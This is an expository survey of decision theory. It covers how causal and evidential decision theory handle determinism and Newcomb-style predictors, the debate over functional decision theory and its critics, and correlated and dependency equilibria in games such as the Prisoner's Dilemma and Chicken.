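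EDT avoids the contradiction by recommending that you raise your hand in both problems. A causal decision theorist has to give up either the sensible bet, or two-boxing in the second problem, or this whole family of theories. Elga finds all three attractive and doesn't choose among them.

### Fusco's reply

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, compares the laws to a predictor. You may be confident that D is true but have no idea what it implies about your hand, because you don't know the state of the world in 1900. As you become more confident that you will raise your hand, you also become more confident that D and the past require it. Fusco therefore argues that someone who starts both problems with the same probabilities may have different ones by the time she acts. Elga's proof shows only that one set of probabilities can't justify both choices.

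Fusco illustrates this with an example in which you live in Hoboken and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. If s is your probability of going, and you treat her as infallible, going is worth $15 × s and staying is worth $10 × (1 − s). At s = 0.25, staying is better, by $7.50 to $3.75. But if you get on the bus, you become increasingly sure that the money is in Secaucus. Once you have settled on either choice, it looks right, whereas in Death in Damascus it looks wrong. Fusco's preferred version of CDT allows both choices, because an option need only look no worse than the other once you are sure you will take it.

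Elga could ask what happens if you face both of his problems at once. Fusco answers that this is a new problem, because the prizes are added together. If the bet on the laws pays more than T, keeping your hand down no longer dominates, so a two-boxer isn't committed to doing it.

But changing expectations can't explain why you should endorse D in the first place. In the calculation based on Lewis's account, denying the law stayed 0.01 ahead at every value of e, so becoming surer that you will endorse it doesn't help. Fusco grants that endorsing D is right when you face that bet alone. CDT recommends this only if you hold D fixed in the first problem, and it recommends keeping your hand down in the second only if you hold H fixed. Neither recommendation then depends on what you expect to do. Elga had considered a theory that holds different things fixed in different problems, but he saw a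 difficulty in saying which to hold fixed when a problem combines both bets.

### Kment's mixture of the two theories

In Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, neither the past nor the laws may vary. You should assess each option on the assumption that it is compatible with everything your decision doesn't affect. If you are sure that those facts settle what you will do, this amounts to following EDT. If you are sure that they leave your options open, it amounts to following CDT. Otherwise, you take a weighted average:

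K(A) = w × V(A) + (1 − w) × U(A)

Here w is the probability that facts beyond your influence settle your act, given that they allow A. You calculate V(A) assuming these facts settle your act, and U(A) assuming they don't.

Suzie is certain of determinism, so Bet 1 is worth −$1 to her and Bet 2 is worth $1. The theory usually recommends endorsing a law you are confident of, but Kment describes an exception involving a law L. There is a 60% chance that L is true and you are determined to deny it, and a 10% chance that L is true and you are determined to endorse it. There is a 30% chance that L is false and your choice is undetermined, in which case you have a one in seven chance of endorsing L. When you assess endorsing L, you set aside the case where you are determined to deny it, which leaves a 25% chance that L is true. When you assess denying L, you set aside the case where you are determined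 to endorse it, which leaves a one in three chance that L is false. Kment concludes that you should deny L, although you are 70% sure it is true.

Kment finds this plausible on reflection, but it would turn out badly for most people who faced the choice. Of 1,000 people, about 143 would endorse L, and 100 of them would be right. About 857 would deny it, and only about 257 of them would be right.

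The theory also makes the right choice in Newcomb's problem depend on physics. Suppose the predictor is 99% reliable and you think the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If you are certain that the past makes your choice only 99.99% likely, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000. If you are certain that the past determines your choice completely, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. Kment replies that the probability of a full box, given that an option is possible, really does jump when the chance reaches 100%. This explains the discontinuity, but it doesn't explain why a difference of 0.01 percentage points should matter so much to a player.

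Even a small doubt is enough to favour one-boxing. Suppose you give determinism a probability of 1% and think you are equally likely to take one box or two. Then w is about 0.005 given that one-boxing is possible, and also given that two-boxing is possible. Taking one box is worth about $502,500 and taking both about $498,500. Kment's theory therefore agrees with CDT when you are certain that your choice is undetermined, but implies that almost anyone who is unsure about determinism should take one box.

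James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, draws the opposite conclusion from determinism. On his view, if the past and the laws leave you only one option, you aren't really making a choice, so you should decide as though they leave you more than one. Kment objects with an example in which you choose between two bets. The first pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. The second costs you $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 if it isn't. Joyce's reasoning seems to recommend the second bet even if you are almost certain that determinism is true.

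### Keeping the laws fixed

Williamson and Sandgren try to repair CDT without adding any EDT to it. They offer two ways to make sure that a law doesn't fail merely because you suppose a different act.

The first uses impossible worlds. To suppose that you deny L, you imagine denying it with the same past and the same laws. This situation is contradictory, but you confine the contradiction to the moment of choice. Endorsing L is then right if L is true and wrong if it isn't, so if you are 99% confident in L, endorsing it has a value of 0.99 and denying it 0.01. This also avoids Elga's contradiction, because it gives some probability to the combinations that his proof sets at zero.

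The second takes the bet to be about the laws of the actual world, regardless of what would have been true if you had acted differently. If L is true here, someone who denied it would be wrong about this world, even if her denial would have required a miracle. When scientists argue about the laws, they surely mean those of the actual world. Williamson and Sandgren reply that a bet about whichever laws would hold after your choice isn't a proper decision problem, because how your options lead to outcomes would depend on what you chose.

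Neither repair helps Suzie. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, propose another for her case. As Kment explains it, an agent should ignore an outcome of an act if she is certain that the two together would violate the actual laws. This removes the $10 win from Bet 1 and the $10 loss from Bet 2, so the rule favors Bet 2.

Kment shows that this repair is too narrow, using an example in which a coin tossed yesterday had a 60% chance of landing tails. P is again the proposition that the past determined Suzie to take the second option. She gets $1 if she wins and nothing if she loses. Her first option wins if P is true or the coin landed heads, and her second wins if P is true and the coin landed tails. She is certain of determinism, so the first option can win only on heads, with a probability of 0.4, while the second wins on tails, with a probability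 of 0.6. But winning and losing are each possible with either option, so the repair removes nothing. CDT still values the first option at 0.4 + 0.6p and the second at 0.6p, where p is her probability for P, so it recommends the first, which is the worse bet.

### Can both stay the same?

Gallow denies both that the past would have been different and that a law would have failed. *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (Schwarz 2023) explains that his theory uses models made up of variables and the influences between them, rather than impossible worlds. You suppose an act by changing the variable for your choice and leaving alone anything it doesn't influence. One model has variables for your choice and for whether the laws hold, and in it the laws would still have held. Another has variables for your choice and for the initial conditions of the universe, and in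 it those conditions would have been the same. No model may contain all three variables, because they can't take every combination of values. So Gallow can accept each claim without inferring that the laws and the initial conditions would both have been the same.

One of Schwarz's eleven objections is about betting. Suppose you are confident that no law fails and that the initial conditions were C. On Gallow's theory, you should accept a favourable bet on each claim. But if someone combines the two bets into a single deal with the same total payoffs, the theory yields no recommendation, because no model contains everything the deal depends on.

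In the comments below the post, Gallow answers that good bets don't always combine into a good bet. You might reasonably bet that a coin won't land heads, or that it won't land tails, but not that it will do neither. This doesn't answer the objection, because Schwarz's deal pays what the two separate bets would have paid, even if only one of the claims is true. A deal that combined Gallow's two coin bets in that way would be acceptable. Schwarz also doubts that a richer model would help, because in a model with all three variables, changing your choice would have to change the past, break a law or produce an impossible combination, and Gallow wanted to avoid each of these results.

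### How a law differs from a predictor

A deterministic law matches your act as well as an infallible forecast would, but nobody has made a forecast or used one to decide whether to put money in a box. That difference shouldn't matter by itself, because Lewis's conditions for a Newcomb problem don't require anyone to form a belief about your choice.

The source of the match matters more. Whether a box contains a million dollars is a separate fact from how many boxes you take, and people have to discover that a predictor is reliable. They might have found that she wasn't. H matches your raised hand because Elga defined H as covering exactly those states of the world that lead, under D, to your raising it. If he had chosen an ordinary fact about 1900, such as whether it rained in Paris on New Year's Day, raising your hand would give you almost no evidence about it, even if the world is deterministic.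 A choice is perfect evidence about the past only when someone describes the past in terms of that choice. Suzie's bets on P are therefore close to bets on what she is about to do, and it is doubtful that she should treat P as beyond her control.

Bet 1 looks foolish because it can't win if determinism is true. But with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, some players take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000 without breaking any law of nature. This difference is a reason to doubt that someone who accepts Bet 2 should also take one box, even if she is sure that the world is deterministic.

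## Is it enough that the predictor computes what you compute?

Suppose the predictor copies your brain into a computer, shows the copy the same two boxes, and fills the real opaque box according to what the copy does. If the copy is perfect and your brain is deterministic, you and the copy go through the same steps and must reach the same answer. Suzie bet on a proposition that Ahmed had defined in terms of her own choice, whereas here your choice matches a separate fact, the contents of a box, because a computation can have only one result.

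Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017) argue in *Functional Decision Theory* that this kind of match should count in a decision whether or not it has a causal explanation. They regard a decision as the output of a mathematical function from the agent's beliefs and goals to an act. CDT and EDT both compare acts, but under functional decision theory (FDT) you ask which output of your own decision function would lead to the best outcome. A prediction can give you a reason to choose differently if it comes from the same function as your choice.

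### Two calculators

If one calculator adds 6288 and 1048 and displays 7336, you can be fairly sure that any other working calculator will display 7336 for the same sum, even if it has a different design and neither calculator affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes such systems as giving the same results "for logical rather than causal reasons".

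Faults weaken this link but don't eliminate it. Suppose you can't work out whether the sum is 7336 or 7326. Each calculator is right 99% of the time, faults are independent, and a faulty calculator displays the wrong one of these two numbers. If you see 7336 on one display, the probability that the other shows it too is 0.99² + 0.01², or about 98%.

Any two calculators on Earth have a common cause somewhere in the history of mathematics and engineering, so Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic separately. Their displays still agree. But if a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, neither colour depends on the other, and buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. Causal dependence counts as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example,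 a scribe who copies the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if it had displayed something else.

The aliens' calculator doesn't violate Reichenbach's principle, which concerns probabilities in the world. Each calculator has a 99% chance of displaying 7336, and the chance that both do is 0.99 × 0.99, as it would be if they were independent, so there is no correlation for a common cause to explain. The displays are correlated only in the beliefs of someone who hasn't done the sum, just as the price of bread was a sign of the sea level only for a baker who didn't know the date. An agent who is still deliberating is in the same position regarding her own decision.

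### The decision rule

FDT's rule uses an operation from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. To apply do(X = k), you set a variable X to the value k, update everything that depends on X, and leave the rest alone. In the notation of the evidential formula, the value of an option A is:

F(A) = Σⱼ v(Oⱼ) × P(Oⱼ | do(f(x) = A))

Here f is the function you use to decide, and x is the information you give it. F(A) measures how good it would be if f returned A. A causal decision theorist sets the act and changes only its effects. Under FDT, you set the output of f, so you also change the output of anything else that computes f on x.

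To apply this rule, you need both probabilities and a map of what depends on what, including what depends on the results of computations. Yudkowsky and Soares take the map as given, and they say that how to draw one is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

Suppose a predictor simulates players and is right 99% of the time. If your function returned one-boxing, the box would probably be full, and if it returned two-boxing, the box would probably be empty. F(one box) is therefore $990,000 and F(both boxes) is $11,000, the same as the evidential values, so FDT recommends taking one box.

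Another predictor looks for a gene that nearly all one-boxers have and nearly all two-boxers lack, without simulating anyone. She may be right just as often. But the gene doesn't compute your decision function, so its presence doesn't depend on that function's output. FDT therefore recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does, and for the same reason it allows Ada to smoke.

| Source of the match | EDT | CDT | FDT |
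|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor simulates you | One box | Both boxes | One box |
| The predictor reads a gene you can't detect | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| A coin will match your choice by accident, as Satan has told you | One box | Both boxes | Both boxes |

FDT disregards both the gene, which is a common cause of the choice and the prediction, and the accidental match, which has no common cause. But a player may not know which kind of predictor she faces. Let s be the probability she assigns to the predictor modelling her reasoning with 99% accuracy, and suppose that otherwise the prediction doesn't depend on her function. One-boxing then beats two-boxing by $980,000 × s − $1,000 in expectation, so FDT recommends it if s is greater than 1/980.

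### Software twins

Suppose two copies of a deterministic program play the Prisoner's Dilemma on separate machines with the same input. With the payoffs used earlier, each copy gets 2 if the program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so FDT recommends cooperating. CDT still recommends defecting, as it did for psychological twins.

The copies have a common cause, the file they were installed from. In the brain-scan version of Newcomb's problem, knowing about property E removed the correlation, but knowing about the file doesn't. Even if an agent has read all of its source code and knows that its twin runs the same code, it may not know what the code will return until the code has finished running. The agent then learns from its own choice what its twin will do. EDT therefore also recommends cooperation, and the tickle defence doesn't remove the conflict with CDT.

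These verdicts stay the same if strangers wrote the second program independently and it happens to compute the same function. The separate origin affects only the evidence an agent has that the functions match. An installation record can show that two machines run the same program, but she would have to test a stranger's program or study how it works. Let m be the probability that it computes her own function, and suppose that if it doesn't, its choice doesn't depend on hers. Cooperating then beats defecting by 2m − 1 under FDT, so she should cooperate if she is more than 50% sure that the functions are the same.

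Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), thinks twins should defect, and that anyone who wants cooperative agents should build them to care about each other. If each twin counted the other's payoff equally with her own, mutual cooperation would be worth 4 to her, mutual defection 2, and either mixed outcome 3. Cooperation would then dominate, and CDT would recommend it. This would be a sensible way to design agents, but it changes what the twins want, so it doesn't settle what two selfish twins should do.

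Copies of a program can also give different outputs if they receive different inputs. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents who can each pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1,000,000. When all the agents have the same information, either they all volunteer and lose $1 each, or none does and they get nothing, so they shouldn't volunteer.

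If each agent has a serial number, the best arrangement is for exactly one agent to volunteer, which brings the other 999 a million dollars each. But the rule above changes the function's output for one input at a time, and it is unclear whether the outputs for the other numbers should change too. loops believes that they wouldn't, and that nobody would volunteer. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning an act for every possible observation. An agent who evaluates policies before taking her own number into account expects about $999,000 from a policy that has exactly one agent volunteer. But there are 1,000 equally good policies like this, one for each number, and FDT doesn't specify how to choose among them.

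### When you can see the prediction

A match can matter under FDT even after you know the prediction. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor put the million in one only if she expected you to take just that box on seeing it full. If you see the million, EDT and CDT both recommend taking the extra $1,000 as well. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, because if your function returned "both boxes" for this observation, you would almost certainly have found the million-dollar box empty.

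*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2019), gives a harsher example. You must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor simulated you, and her note explains that she put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right box. If she had expected you to take the left box, she would have put nothing in it. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion cases.

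FDT recommends going left and taking the bomb. Going right always costs $100, whereas someone who goes left will almost always find no bomb. Even if burning to death were as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the risk would cost a trillionth of a dollar on average. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) defends FDT's verdicts against proposed counterexamples, and people with this policy do nearly always do better, which is a good reason to want it before the predictor runs her simulation. But once you can see the bomb, going left only kills you, because your choice is no longer evidence about whether the bomb is there.

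Schwarz describes a case with no predictor, in which a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable. He also thinks his father once faced the same decision and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he might never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, although he already exists and his choice can't change that. His father computed what he is now computing, as a predictor would, but that seems a poor reason for him to make himself miserable.

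### Supposing the impossible

The rule also requires a calculation that may not make sense. If your function returns one-boxing for your situation, it does so by mathematical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To calculate F(both boxes), you have to suppose that it returns two-boxing instead, which is impossible. Philosophers use the term "counterpossible" for a claim about what would follow from an impossibility.

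Schwarz points out that mathematicians suppose impossible things whenever they prove something by contradiction, but that everything follows from a contradiction. So if FDT returned two-boxing when it doesn't, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. The supposition also creates a problem for the agent's probabilities, because she presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which may logically imply that her function does not return two-boxing.

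Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. jessicata (2026) disagrees in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*. If a consistent mathematical theory is strong enough to prove what each halting program returns, then supposing that such a program returned something else contradicts a theorem. jessicata concludes that the facts FDT needs don't exist.

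Mathematicians can suppose that an unproved conjecture is false because, for all they know, it is. An agent who is still deliberating could treat each possible output of her function the same way, and work out what she would expect if she learned that the function returned it. But Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that this would turn FDT into a kind of EDT. Learning that her function returns one-boxing would be evidence that she has the gene, so she should take one box after all. Counting only evidence about other algorithms wouldn't solve the problem, because a program could check people for the gene and fill the box accordingly.

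In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek, who favours CDT, thinks defenders of FDT can often avoid impossible suppositions. "The function you use to decide" can mean the function you actually use, or whichever function you would be using in the situation you imagine. On the second reading, you only have to suppose that you think differently, which is possible. Kocurek argues that this gives FDT's usual verdicts. The first reading is needed only if an agent is certain that she would use the same function whatever it returned. Few people could be certain of that, though an AI system with access to its own source code might be.

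The second reading works well when the predictor has studied you, because if you thought differently, she would have studied someone who thought differently. It also works for two installations of one file, if you suppose the file was different. But the strangers' program would have been the same whatever you were like, because nothing connected them with you. Someone who uses this reading should therefore cooperate with a copy and defect against an equivalent program that strangers built. FDT can avoid the impossible supposition when there is a common cause, but needs it to recommend cooperation when there isn't one.

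Kocurek also thinks that philosophers can make sense of such suppositions. In one approach, you imagine that some of the words in a statement mean something else, and consider what would then be true. Probabilities stay coherent if the theorist keeps her own logical vocabulary fixed and lets only the agent's words change meaning. He acknowledges that this isn't a complete theory, because the context has to determine which changes of meaning are reasonable. A twin who reinterprets the output of her own program would still have to decide whether to reinterpret the stranger's too.

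### Which processes count as the same?

FDT also assumes that there is a fact about which function a machine computes. MacAskill describes a foreign calculator that puts a minus sign before a number only when ours wouldn't. For 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. If the minus sign has its usual meaning there, the calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the sum. If the people who use it write positive numbers with a minus sign, it does the same sum as ours in another notation. MacAskill thinks the machine itself doesn't determine which description is right, and that the same is true of a predictor's simulation.

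If any mapping between two processes is enough for them to compute the same function, too many things will compute your decision function. MacAskill imagines that some part of the US economy happens to have the same structure as that function. You would then have to suppose that the economy changes with your decision, which could alter the value of your options for no good reason.

Near-copies raise the same difficulty. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether your brother's algorithm, or the next version of an AI model, would have produced a different output if yours had. This question arises even in the standard Newcomb problem, because a predictor's model of you is unlikely to be exact. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for an imperfect model by putting the match at 99%. But if that figure is only the predictor's past success rate, a predictor who reads your genes could have the same rate, and Yudkowsky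 and Soares need some other reason to treat the two predictors differently.

### Nationality, genes and gradual change

MacAskill also objects that predictors can succeed in many ways without computing anything like your decision. Perhaps Scots tend to take one box and the English both, and the predictor asks only where you come from, or perhaps she knows how you chose in the past. FDT would then recommend taking both boxes. He concludes that FDT recommends this in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although people who favour one-boxing don't usually base their view on how the predictor works.

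The nationality example is weaker than it looks, because players know their own nationality. If the predictor uses only nationality, a Scot can expect a full box whichever option she takes, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the money, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes. The same is true if the prediction is based on past choices that the player remembers. The objection works only if the predictor uses a sign that the player can't observe, such as the gene. In that case one-boxers get rich while FDT recommends taking both boxes, so FDT's defenders can't rely only on the fact that one-boxers get rich.

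MacAskill then imagines changing such a sign step by step. At first, a simple physical condition makes people take one box and, separately, causes the money to be there. FDT treats this like the gene and recommends taking both boxes. Then an agent is added who examines the condition, works out that it will lead to one-boxing, and puts the money in the box. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to switch to one-boxing, and he finds it arbitrary that adding an agent to the middle of the causal chain should matter so much. Defenders could reply that they needn't switch, because an agent who only reads the condition isn't computing the player's decision.

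That reply doesn't work for his second sequence, in which the condition becomes slightly more complicated at each step until it amounts to a full simulation of the player. FDT recommends taking both boxes at the beginning of the sequence and one box at the end, so at some step a tiny physical change must reverse the recommendation.

### Pragmatic FDT

A version of the theory that appeared in 2026, called pragmatic FDT, tries to answer MacAskill and Bentham's Bulldog without defining an algorithm or explaining impossible suppositions. An agent who follows it decides in four steps:

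1. She works out what CDT recommends and the expected value of doing it.
2. She looks for processes in the world that are probably equivalent to her own decision process.
3. For each one, she finds the best way to decide if her decision also fixed what that process does. She weights the result by the probability that the equivalence is real, and otherwise assumes that the world behaves as CDT expects.
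4. She uses the equivalence with the highest expected value if it beats the value from the first step. If none does, she follows CDT.

Two processes are equivalent in this sense if you can turn one into the other by relabelling their inputs and outputs. If f and g are the functions they compute, r relabels inputs and t relabels outputs, the condition is:

g(r(x)) = t(f(x))

For the two calculators, r leaves the sum unchanged and t reverses the sign, so 7336 on one becomes −7336 on the other. This relabelling works even if nobody knows what the minus sign means in the foreign country. A relabelling can also cover only some inputs. For example, two negotiators might respond to low offers in the same way and have nothing else in common.

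An equivalence is usable only if the agent can find it, check it and gain something by acting on it. To check one, she might compare source code, or search for inputs on which the two processes give different results. She might also put a supposed predictor through randomised trials, to see whether the forecasts follow people's decisions or just some trait that usually goes with them. This deals with the US economy, since nobody has shown how a person could identify part of it with her own decision process and profit from the match. It also gives separate advice for different predictors:

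| Predictor | Pragmatic FDT's advice |
|---|---|
| Goes by nationality or a gene | Both boxes |
| Is a perceptive person with good instincts about people | Usually both boxes |
| Runs a full simulation | One box |
| Runs a full simulation, but the agent can tell whether she is in it | One box if simulated, both boxes if real |

In the last row, the real agent gets $1,001,000 because her simulated counterpart's choice has already led the predictor to fill the box. The advice therefore changes twice as predictors and agents become more sophisticated.

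Supporters of pragmatic FDT think these changes are correct, because each one occurs where a usable equivalence appears or becomes more valuable. That is a reasonable answer when the agent is unsure how the predictor works. If m is her probability that the predictor runs a perfect simulation of her, and the alternative is a prediction that doesn't depend on her decision, the expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is $1,000,000 × m − $1,000. The advice changes at m = 0.001, where the two options are equally good, so someone who misjudges m slightly near that point loses very little. EDT has a similar threshold at a reliability of 0.5005, and people don't generally find that strange.

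But MacAskill can suppose that the agent knows exactly how the sign works at every step, so that she has no uncertainty for m to measure. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000 if the sign isn't equivalent to her decision process, and one-boxing is better by $999,000 if it is. Adding one more small component can change the comparison by a million dollars, and saying that a usable equivalence has appeared doesn't explain why so much should depend on it.

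Pragmatic FDT could avoid this jump if it treated equivalence as a matter of degree. Suppose the transparent box held $2,000,000 instead of $1,000. Almost any player would take both boxes, and so would a simulation of her, but her genes would be the same, so a gene reader would still predict that she takes one. A sign partway along the sequence might respond to the larger prize but not to some subtler consideration that would also change her mind. The agent could replace m with the proportion of such changes that the sign responds to, which could rise gradually from 0 to 1. She would have to decide which changes to include, because the gene and the simulation may match her actual choice equally well. Pragmatic FDT doesn't include this measure, but its method of searching for inputs that separate two processes would supply the data.

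These tests don't depend on where a process came from. If a program written by strangers followed the agent's decision through every change, it would pass as easily as a copy of the agent. Pragmatic FDT would then recommend cooperating with it, even though the program and the agent had no common cause.

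## Can players' choices be correlated if nothing coordinates them?

Few of us will play against a program that follows our reasoning step by step, but we constantly forecast each other's choices. In a game, each player's forecast of the other can replace the predictor's forecast in Newcomb's problem. If two strangers can't communicate, nothing seems to make their choices agree. It is less obvious whether each can still treat her own choice as evidence about the other's, or what she should do if she can.

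### Two Newcomb problems side by side

Lewis argued that a Prisoner's Dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each player, with the other player's choice serving as the prediction. He used Newcomb's prizes to make the match exact. Two separated players can each take $1,000 or leave it, and each receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves theirs. The best way to predict what you will do is to put a replica of you in your situation and watch, and the most readily available replica is another person in the same situation, such as the other player.

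How good a replica must she be? Let q be the probability that she does what you do, whichever option you take. Let T be your payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. Then:

V(cooperate) = R × q + S × (1 − q)

V(defect) = T × (1 − q) + P × q

Cooperating has the higher value when q is greater than (T − S) ÷ (T − S + R − P). This formula gives the same thresholds as Lewis's rule, which are 3/4 for the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and 0.5005 for Newcomb's prizes. If the payoff for defecting alone were 6 instead of 3, q would have to exceed 6/7, or about 86%.

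Lewis would defect however alike the players were. When q is 0.8, one pair in five makes different choices, and EDT and CDT still disagree. This case therefore avoids the objection that players who are certain to match face no dilemma because the two outcomes in which they choose differently can't happen.

Lewis also used the comparison against people who dismiss Newcomb's problem as far-fetched, since Prisoner's Dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life". The game is certainly common, but whether players often have good reason to put q above the threshold depends on where a correlation between their choices could come from.

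### Three kinds of equilibrium

Game theorists look for equilibria, patterns of play in which each player does as well as she can given the pattern. Call the players Ann and Bob. Let p(s, t) be the probability that Ann does s and Bob does t, and let u(s, t) be Ann's payoff if they do. In the conditions below, s is any act that Ann performs with positive probability and s′ is any alternative. Matching conditions must hold for Bob.

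In a Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, the choices are independent, so that p(s, t) = p(s) × p(t), and neither player can gain by changing her own:

Σₜ u(s, t) × p(t) ≥ Σₜ u(s′, t) × p(t)

In a correlated equilibrium, the choices may depend on each other. Each player learns only her own part of the pattern and gains nothing by departing from it:

Σₜ u(s, t) × p(t | s) ≥ Σₜ u(s′, t) × p(t | s)

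In a dependency equilibrium, which Spohn proposed, each player does best by expected payoff conditional on her own action:

Σₜ u(s, t) × p(t | s) ≥ Σₜ u(s′, t) × p(t | s′)

The last two conditions differ by one prime mark. In a correlated equilibrium, Ann evaluates switching to s′ using the probabilities she assigned to Bob's choices when she learned that her part was s. In a dependency equilibrium, she updates those probabilities because she treats her switch as evidence about his choice. CDT compares options in the first way and EDT in the second.

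If Ann never does s′, the probability p(t | s′) is undefined. Spohn avoids this problem by starting with patterns in which every outcome has a positive probability, then letting the probabilities of the unwanted outcomes shrink towards zero.

### A referee with three cards

Correlated equilibria can help players in some games. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

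| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a referee draws one of three cards at random. On one card both drivers swerve, on another only Ann does, and on the third only Bob does. The referee tells each driver only his or her own move. If Ann hears "swerve", Bob is equally likely to have heard "swerve" or "drive on". Swerving is then worth (6 + 2) ÷ 2, or 4, and driving on is worth (7 + 0) ÷ 2, or 3.5. If she hears "drive on", she knows Bob heard "swerve", so driving on gets her 7 instead of 6. She should follow the instruction in either case, and so should Bob. They average 5 each, compared with 4⅔ in the only Nash equilibrium where both use the same strategy.

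Ann's choice seems to help her guess Bob's, which would be odd if she is free to choose. Aumann replies that her evidence is the information that led to her choice, not the choice itself. The referee's instruction has the same role as Ada's craving for a cigarette. Once Ann has heard the instruction, she learns nothing more about Bob from swerving, so the same choice is best under EDT and CDT.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma again

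A referee can't get rational players to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma this way. If Ann hears "cooperate", she may learn something about what Bob heard, but defecting is still better for her by 1 whatever he does. No correlated equilibrium can therefore give cooperation any probability, so mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. It is also the only Nash equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium.

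In a version by Aumann, a lone defector gets 6. If a public coin toss decided which player would cooperate alone, each would average 3, more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. But the player chosen to cooperate would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, and so would defect.

Now consider this pattern of play for the usual payoffs:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 3/8 | 1/8 |
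| Ann defects | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Ann cooperates with probability 3/8 + 1/8, or 1/2. Given that she cooperates, Bob cooperates with probability 3/8 ÷ 1/2, or 3/4, so her expected payoff is 2 × 3/4 + 0 × 1/4 = 1.5. Given that she defects, he cooperates with probability 1/4, so her expected payoff is 3 × 1/4 + 1 × 3/4 = 1.5. Neither act gives her a higher expected payoff, and the same holds for Bob, so the pattern is a dependency equilibrium.

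This distribution of choices isn't a correlated equilibrium. If Ann learned that her part was to cooperate and defected instead, while Bob still cooperated with probability 3/4, her expected payoff would be 3 × 3/4 + 1 × 1/4 = 2.5.

The pattern belongs to a family that Spohn describes, with one member for every x from 0 to 1:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | x(1 + x)/2 |
| Only Ann cooperates | x(1 − x)/2 |
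| Only Bob cooperates | x(1 − x)/2 |
| Both defect | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

Each player cooperates with probability x and expects a payoff of 1 + x. When x is strictly between 0 and 1, the probability that the other player cooperates is higher by exactly 1/2 given that you cooperate than given that you defect. The other player's cooperation is worth 2 to you, so this difference is worth 1, which equals what you lose by cooperating. The average reliability is 3/4 for all these values of x, in line with Lewis's rule.

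Both players defect when x is 0 and cooperate when x is 1. When x is 1, Ann expects a payoff of 2. She has no reason to switch to defecting as long as she thinks Bob is at most 50% likely to cooperate given that she defects, because defecting would then be worth at most 3 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2 = 2.

Dependency equilibria therefore allow cooperation, but they also allow many other outcomes. In one of them, there is a 1/3 chance each that both players cooperate, that both defect, and that only Bob cooperates. Ann's expected payoff is then 2 and Bob's is 1, the same as he would get from mutual defection. In a game called Hi-Lo, two players get 2 each if they both choose "high", 1 each if they both choose "low" and nothing if their choices differ. If each player is certain that the other's choice will differ from hers, whichever option she picks, both options are worth 0 to her, and this is also a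 dependency equilibrium.

In a later paper with Mantas Radzvilas and Gerard Rothfus, Spohn considers adding a rule that players should choose an equilibrium only if no other equilibrium is better for some player and worse for none. This rule would select mutual cooperation over mutual defection. But Ann can't choose how her act is correlated with Bob's. If she has no reason to think that he is like her, it doesn't help her that cooperation would be an equilibrium for players who had such a reason.

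### Independent signals give independent choices

Signals like the referee's instructions can make choices depend on each other only if the signals themselves do. Brandenburger (2006), in *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?*, gives a short proof. Suppose Ann observes a signal α before choosing, and Bob observes β. The proof needs one condition, which must hold for every pair of signals that can occur:

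p(s, t | α, β) = p(s | α) × p(t | β)

This means that each player's choice depends only on her own signal, and that once you know both signals, one choice tells you nothing more about the other. Now suppose the signals are independent, so that p(α, β) = p(α) × p(β). Adding up over all the signals gives:

p(s, t) = Σ p(s, t | α, β) × p(α, β)

= Σ p(s | α) × p(t | β) × p(α) × p(β)

= [Σ p(s | α) × p(α)] × [Σ p(t | β) × p(β)]

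= p(s) × p(t)

The second line uses the condition and the independence of the signals. The third separates the terms about Ann from the terms about Bob, and each bracket is the overall probability of one player's choice.

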